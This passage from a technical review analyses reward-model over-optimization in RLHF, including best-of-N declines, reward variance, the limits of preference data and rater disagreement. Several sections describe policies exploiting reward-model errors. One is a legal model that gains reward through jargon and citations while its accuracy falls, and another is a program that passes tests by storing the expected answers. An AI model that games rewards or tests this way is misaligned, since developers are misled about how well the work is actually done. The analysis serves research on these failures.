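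They tested 13 reward models on five tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all in programming. With the Eurus reward model, accuracy peaked at $N=2$ and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by $N=32$. Three others did worse than random choice from the start. One of these, with 340 billion parameters, lost 7.6 points, and Starling lost 16.5.

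Gui and colleagues ran a separate test on mathematics problems, with 256 responses to each, and found no statistically clear decline for any of four reward models that took both the question and the answer as input. Such declines seem to be uncommon at these values of $N$, but they could still occur at larger ones.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much faster decline in a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the average training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test was 43 percentage points below its initial level, and the answers contained more citations and legal jargon. The reward was almost uncorrelated with correctness during training, so an initial rise in accuracy was unlikely. The reported KL at step 45 is only about 0.007. A KL that small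 over whole responses could change accuracy by at most about 6 points, so the figure is probably a per-token average and not comparable with the KL values above.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Training can give disappointing results even when the policy hasn't exploited the reward model's errors. It can also be slow because the reward model gives the policy's likely responses nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

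As in the previous section's example of policy training, a gradient step changes a response's parameter in proportion to its probability and to the gap between its reward and the average. If all likely responses have nearly the same reward, these changes are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

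A reward variance 1,000 times smaller thus makes this minimum time ten times longer. The theorem covers policies that generate text token by token, trained with exact gradients and very small steps. It applies to both the learned and the true reward.

Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that gives three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can rank them perfectly and still train a policy very slowly. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a policy quickly if it scores one good and reasonably likely response much higher than all the others. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

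In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They built five reward models from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and those of other models. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true rewards while keeping their order. The table shows four of the six and the true reward. All rewards are on a comparable scale.

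| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

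Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the compressed reward, which was designed to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly. An average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

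For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward could beat training on the true one. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. More training therefore helps when the problem is low variance, but can hurt when the reward model has errors to exploit.

### How well held-out accuracy predicts the result

Held-out accuracy predicts best-of-N performance fairly well. *RewardBench 2* compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their results in choosing among 16 responses on seven other tests, and found a correlation of 0.87. In the study by Gui and colleagues, limiting $N$ clearly helped in only nine of 130 cases. Accuracy at ranking responses distinguished these cases from the others about as well as a measure designed to use only the top scores. But eight of the nine were in programming, so ranking accuracy may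 mainly have identified a difficult task.

Both studies tested only small $N$. Gao and colleagues went up to $N=1{,}000$ and found only weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of data. Larger $N$ puts more weight on rare responses that hardly affect average accuracy. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, best-of-$N$ performance eventually declined even though ranking accuracy was 0.83.

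Accuracy is a weaker guide for policy training. Reward models with quite different scores on *RewardBench 2* produced about equally good language models. The study trained language models with only 17 reward models and counted the best checkpoint from each, which hides any later decline. A low score is still a useful warning, but among decent reward models the benchmark is little help in predicting which will work best. Accuracy on the current policy's own responses is more relevant than accuracy on a public benchmark, but the compressed reward shows that it isn't enough either.

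### Gold models and their errors

A gold model only approximates human judgment. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with human preferences on 75.2 percent of validation pairs, although some of the disagreement probably comes from inconsistency among the raters. Gao and colleagues show their gold model making an error on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It scored the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48 and a definition of a pothole, selected by best-of-30,000, at 0.55.

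If the gold model and the reward model share an error, the gold model scores that error as true quality, and the experiment understates over-optimization by human standards. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results may not transfer to real settings. All their reward models were based on GPT-3. Aouad and colleagues used gold and learned reward models from different model families, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

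Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that tested for over-optimization using human data without a gold model. They split human comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. When they optimized a policy against one reward model, the improvement stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. This test can't detect errors that both halves of the data produce.

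The average can also hide harm. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot's success rate rose during training while one kind of failure became more common.

### What causes the decline

We can't tell from a falling curve alone whether noise, missing data or misspecification caused it. If the true values are normal and the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, a fixed share of every increase in the score is real, so such errors can't fully explain a decline. Gao and colleagues make this argument and attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. Other kinds of noise can cause a decline, however. Gui and colleagues prove that if normal errors are largest for sufficiently bad responses, best-of-N eventually does worse than random choice as N grows.

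In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the labels always matched the gold scores, so random labeling mistakes didn't cause the over-optimization. More data and larger reward models both reduced it, but neither result identifies the cause. A larger reward model may be able to represent the gold scores more closely, which would point to misspecification, or it may just generalize better from the same data.

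In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining the reward model as the policy changed reduced over-optimization over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three. Gao and colleagues had predicted such diminishing returns. By their formula, dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the gain, so going from one round to three adds $1.10\,\beta d$, and going from three to six adds only $0.69\,\beta d$. The improvement suggests that missing data caused part of the over-optimization, but a retrained reward model may also be better simply because it was trained on more comparisons. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to hold the number of comparisons fixed and change only which policy's responses they cover. Lambert describes which errors cause these failures as a question that is still open.

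## Which assumptions hold in RLHF

The impossibility theorems concern functions of sets and points, not language models. An argument that carries them over to RLHF needs five premises:

1. The data come from a fixed distribution, and nobody can label other responses later.
2. The goal is to get close to the best possible response.
3. The true objective may be as hard to optimize as the worst functions in the theorems.
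4. The labels are exact values of the true objective.
5. The optimizer is strong enough to find responses that the reward model overrates.

If the first four assumptions hold, no algorithm can guarantee a near-best response. If the fifth also holds, the response an algorithm finds may be much worse than its score indicates.

Developers are better off if premise 1, 2, 3 or 5 fails, but worse off if premise 4 fails. One rater's comparisons can't contain more information than exact values for the same responses, because anyone with the exact values could turn them into comparisons and add noise.

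### Labels on new responses

In the example with ten groups of 100 elements and 10 million worthless ones, 1,000 random sets almost never show which group is good. An optimizer that can query in two rounds can find the good group with about 10.5 million queries. It first queries the value of every single element, which identifies the 1,000 that are worth something. Then it queries every pair of those 1,000. A pair is worth 1 if both elements belong to the same bad group and 2 otherwise, so the good elements are the ones that never appear in a pair worth 1. Querying every pair of all the elements in a single round would take 50 trillion queries.

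*An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2018) studies this kind of querying in general. Each round can contain polynomially many queries, and the optimizer chooses them using the answers from earlier rounds. For monotone submodular functions, the paper's algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the greedy algorithm's 63 percent in a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$, while the greedy algorithm needs $k$ rounds. Ene and Nguyễn (2018) independently reached a similar result in *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time*.

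The algorithm adds elements in large blocks. To find a block, it estimates how much each remaining element adds to a random set of the others, discards the elements that add little, and repeats until a random block is good enough. Each round therefore samples from a better pool than the last.

A constant ratio is impossible with far fewer than $\log n$ rounds. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (Li, Liu and Vondrák, 2020) constructs functions whose elements lie in hidden layers, where each round of queries reveals only the next layer. It proves that the guarantee after $r$ rounds falls short of 63 percent by at least a constant times $1/r$, for $r$ up to about $\log n$.

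Choosing queries carefully in advance helps much less than choosing them in stages, using earlier answers to pick later queries. For a function with curvature $c$, the optimizer can query each element alone and take the $k$ best, which guarantees a fraction $1-c$ of the optimal value, as Balkanski and Singer (2018) point out in *Approximation Guarantees for Adaptive Sampling*. With $c=0.9$, this guarantee is 10 percent, compared with 9 percent from random samples and nearly 63 percent from enough adaptive rounds.

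In a further round of RLHF, people label responses from the trained policy and developers refit the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulates four such rounds, using a gold model instead of people to label comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended up negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at KL divergences that large. This held even when each reward model was trained on only the newest comparisons, so that the amount of data didn't grow. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from which responses the comparisons cover. Keeping all the old comparisons worked better still.

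The results above came from restarting each round at the base policy. When training continued from the latest policy instead, new labels didn't fix the over-optimization that had already occurred, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The paper attributes this to the policy's loss of variety.

### Online training on old labels

Researchers often call a method "online" if it samples responses from the current policy during training, even if the labels come from a reward model fitted to the original comparisons and not from people. Such a method gains no new information about human preferences, so premise 1 still holds.

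Online methods nevertheless do better than offline ones such as DPO. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss function for both and measured quality by win rate under a gold preference model. On all four of their data sets, online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate, though both kinds of training eventually over-optimized.

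*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) found the same gap in a more tightly controlled test. The online version of DPO sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-ranked as a new comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred summaries from models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summaries written by people.

| Training | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
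|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, starting from the untrained policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The reward models and the policies learned from the same comparisons, so in theory the two methods should have done equally well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model needs fewer comparisons than a policy, and the later training only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. In support of this, separate reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than policies trained directly on the same data. But Tang and colleagues found little relation between how well a policy classifies pairs and how well it writes, so the explanation isn't settled. Either way,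 the gap comes from using existing labels better, so it doesn't measure the value of collecting new ones.

### A better response instead of the best one

The theorems compare the optimizer's choice with the best possible input. Developers usually want a policy that beats the base policy or last year's model, which is a much weaker goal. In the example with ten groups, a random set is worth about 0.01 on average, while the best of 1,000 samples is usually worth 1. Returning that sample achieves only 1 percent of the best possible value, but about 100 times the average value of a random set.

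Developers can also check whether a new policy improves on the base policy. A thousand fresh human comparisons between the two are enough to measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Developers have no similar test for how close a policy is to the best possible one, because nobody knows what that is.

The lower bound based on policy coverage still applies to the weaker goal if the better policy gives responses that are rare under the base policy. A poor reward model can also make best-of-N worse than picking a response at random.

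Some objectives are so hard to maximize that a weaker goal is necessary even with new queries. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards such as

$$r(a)=\max\{0,\ \theta\cdot a-0.9\},$$

where the optimizer chooses a point $a$ on the unit sphere and $\theta$ is an unknown direction of length 1. This is a neural network with a single unit. The reward is zero except close to $\theta$. In 100 dimensions, a random point earns a nonzero reward less than once in $10^{36}$ tries, and a zero reveals almost nothing about where $\theta$ is. Finding the maximum takes exponentially many queries, even if every answer is exact and every query can depend on the earlier ones.

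Dong, Yang and Ma therefore aim for a local maximum, a point that no small step improves. Their algorithm alternates between moving to the point with the highest predicted reward and refitting the model so that its values, slopes and curvature are accurate near the points just visited. For many classes of functions, this takes only polynomially many queries. Here too, the model only needs to be accurate along the optimizer's path. However, every point in the flat region of the example counts as a local maximum, so the guarantee doesn't help there. The optimizer needs to start where the reward already varies, and a base policy that sometimes gives good responses meets that requirement.

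### Are human preferences a hard case?

It is easy to turn a coverage function into a prompt. Suppose a user asks for 100 books from a catalog of 10 million and wants each book to teach something new. The good group is 100 books on different useful subjects, and each bad group is 100 books that all make the same point. If the books were identified only by random numbers, we could hardly ever tell from ratings of random lists which group was good.

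A pretrained language model has more information than that. Its training data includes descriptions of many of the books, so it can identify which ones repeat each other. In effect, it has the lists of covered items that make coverage functions much easier to optimize. But such lists aren't enough if the items have unknown weights, which here are how much the user cares about each subject. Pretraining also gives the model some evidence about these weights, since people often write about what they value.

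RLHF also needs surprisingly little data. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *RLHF and IIA* that fewer than a hundred thousand bits of human feedback have greatly improved language models, and one comparison supplies at most one bit. Reward models with billions of parameters can probably learn from so little only because pretraining has already provided most of the structure. This shows that preferences are easy to predict on typical responses and that some improvement is possible. It doesn't show that the best responses can be found, since coverage functions are also predictable from samples and their best sets can still be impossible to find.

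Smoothness is also a weak argument, though it seems plausible that changing one word usually changes a response's quality only slightly. Dong, Yang and Ma show that a smoothed version of their reward is just as hard to maximize, and the lower bounds for convex minimization from samples also cover functions of limited steepness.

More specific structure helps. If the reward is a strictly increasing function of a linear score, with suitably bounded derivatives, every local maximum is global and polynomially many queries are enough. The guarantee for pessimism with pairwise comparisons also relies on a linear reward. Premise 3 remains open because nobody has shown that human preferences have this form in the features of a pretrained model, that they belong to another class that is easy to optimize from samples, or that they are a hard case.

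### Comparisons instead of values

A developer learns from a comparison which response is better, but not by how much. This matters when a model can't do its best on every prompt and has to trade one prompt against another. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) uses voting theory to show how much can be lost. The paper assumes that pretraining gives a language model $m$ strategies for answering, and that later training only decides which strategy to use for each query. It also assumes that the language model can't tell some queries apart and must therefore treat them alike.

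For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is provably an objective on which the best achievable model is better than the trained model by a factor of at least order $\sqrt m$. This holds even if the algorithm sees every possible comparison without noise, can request comparisons during training, and has unlimited computing power.

Suppose, for example, that a model has 100 strategies and can't distinguish ten equally common kinds of query, each with a different top-ranked strategy. For nine of the kinds, every strategy is worth about 0.01. For the tenth, the top strategy is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Using that strategy for every query gives an average of 0.109. But the rankings would be the same whichever kind had the large difference in value, so an algorithm that sees only rankings can guarantee at most 0.019, by choosing at random among the ten top-ranked strategies.

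This limit comes from the type of label, not the sample size. In the theorem for coverage functions, the labels are exact and an impractically large number of samples would solve the problem. Here the algorithm already has every comparison, so only a different type of label would help. In the example, numerical scores for the top-ranked responses to 50 random queries would almost certainly reveal the important strategy. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor using a number of scores that grows only like $\log^2 m$.

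*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm limited to comparisons can always select the most preferred model from those available. It also tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that the loss on some of them rose steadily during training. This shows that trade-offs between prompts occur in practice, but not how much they reduce value.

Standard RLHF tends to reject compromises. Suppose strategy A is worth 1 on two queries and 0 on a third, while strategy C is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. C has the higher total, but A beats it on two of the three queries. Zhao and colleagues think that backtracking, where a model stops to check and correct its reasoning, is a similar compromise because it lengthens every answer but fixes some that would have been wrong. They gave a language model pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, and it usually preferred the answer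 without backtracking. That preference is reasonable when both answers are correct. The test shows only the disadvantage of backtracking, because it left out cases where backtracking fixes a wrong answer.

### What noise reveals

A single comparison doesn't show how much better one response is than another, but under the Bradley–Terry model, raters' choices are noisy in a way that lets us infer this from how often they prefer the better response.

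Zhao and colleagues doubt that real noise is so informative. Someone would have to know in advance exactly how the size of a difference in quality affects the rater's choices, and the data can't confirm that relationship. A rater might plausibly choose between responses of quality $u$ and $v$ with probabilities proportional to $u$ and $v$ instead. Responses of quality 1 and 0.5 to one prompt would then produce the same 67 percent preference as responses of quality 0.01 and 0.005 to another, so comparisons wouldn't reveal which prompt matters more. Under this rule, the possible loss grows to a factor of order $m$.

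### Raters who disagree

A reward model fits one scale to comparisons from many people. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how well this serves people on average. They assume that each person has their own utilities $u$ between 0 and 1 and follows a Bradley–Terry model, preferring $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\tau(u(y)-u(y')))$. A larger $\tau$ means more consistent choices.

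Suppose that $\tau=5$ and that a fifth of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.11. The average utility of A is 0.2, more than twice the 0.088 of B, yet B wins 51 percent of comparisons. The users who prefer A care about nine times as much as the others, but their choices are only somewhat more consistent. They choose A 99 percent of the time, while the others choose B 63 percent of the time, so the comparisons give too little weight to the strong preference for A.

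If each person supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method can fall short of the best average utility by a factor of

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\tau}}{1-e^{-\tau}},$$

even with infinitely many people. This is 1.08 for $\tau=1$ and 2.5 for $\tau=5$. For large $\tau$, RLHF and DPO can lose at least about twice as much as this minimum, and if the policy also has to stay within a given KL divergence of the base policy, their worst loss can grow exponentially with $\tau$. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in direct comparison, achieves the minimum. Many repeated comparisons by the same person would remove the problem in principle, because they would reveal that person's utilities.

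The format of the questions can also cause a reward model to learn the wrong preferences. Xu and colleagues trained one on sets of four responses, three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. In their setup, a large majority preferred GPT-4's answers, but the reward model learned to score GPT-3.5's higher. If 70 percent of raters like GPT-4's style and split evenly among its three responses, each gets about 23 percent of the votes, while the single GPT-3.5 response gets 30. The standard model treats all four as separate options, even though three are nearly the same. The problem is much smaller when raters compare two responses at a time, as they usually do.

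When raters disagree, the majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then no scores can put all three pairs in the right order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Pourpart, 2026) proves that richer features reduce one part of the reward model's error, because the model can distinguish more responses, but increase another part, because they expose more comparisons that no single score can rank consistently.

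### Weak and strong optimizers

An overrated response does no harm if the optimizer never finds it. Best-of-N with a small N is unlikely to draw a rare one, as in the example of one bad score in a million. This fits the results for N up to 32, where accuracy rarely fell on tasks other than programming.

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, but policy training has no such built-in limit. Suppose the base policy gives a response that the reward model overrates once in a million samples. Best-of-7 has a KL divergence of about 1.1 from the base policy and returns that response at most seven times in a million. A trained policy with the same KL divergence could give it 10 percent of the time.

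The response still has to be sampled during training, and the chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 samples from the base policy is about 10 percent. But reward models often overrate whole families of responses, such as those in a certain style, and sampling any member can start moving the policy toward that family. As the policy moves, it produces responses that used to be rare much more often. This is consistent with the usual pattern that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes, in which true reward improves at first and then often begins to fall.

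Whether premise 5 holds depends on how hard the developer optimizes. It usually fails for small N and short training, and often holds for long training against a fixed reward model. Stopping early gives up some possible improvement but limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

Some tasks don't need a learned objective. Tests can check a program, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. These rewards aren't fitted to human labels, and the optimizer can query them on any response it produces, so the theorems about learning an objective from samples don't apply.

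A reward of this kind can still miss the intended goal. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may be a wrong translation of the original problem. Tests check only some of a program's possible inputs, so they reintroduce a sampling problem. A program that fails on 1 percent of inputs passes 100 random tests 37 percent of the time, and a program that has stored the expected answers passes all of them.

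Search can also remain hard even when every reward is exact. If only a correct proof earns a reward and the base policy almost never produces one, the optimizer must search the same flat landscape as in the single-unit example.

### The premises compared

| Assumption | Does it hold in RLHF? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The data come from a fixed distribution | Holds for fixed data sets, including online training with an unchanged reward model. Fails when people label the current policy's responses. | New labels can correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit. More sampling without new labels adds no information about human preferences. |
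| The goal is the best possible response | Usually fails. Developers want to improve on a base policy. | Large improvements are possible despite the theorems, but they depend on policy coverage and the quality of the reward model. |
| The true objective may be as hard as the worst case | Unknown | The theorems don't prove that RLHF must fail, and accurate predictions on typical responses don't prove that it is safe to optimize hard. |
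| The labels are exact values | Fails. Labels are noisy comparisons from people who disagree. | Some losses remain even with unlimited comparisons. Numerical scores or repeated comparisons by the same people can reduce them. |
| The optimizer is strong enough to find the errors | Usually fails for small N and short training. Often holds for long training against a fixed reward model. | The same reward model can be safe for light optimization and unsafe for heavy optimization. |
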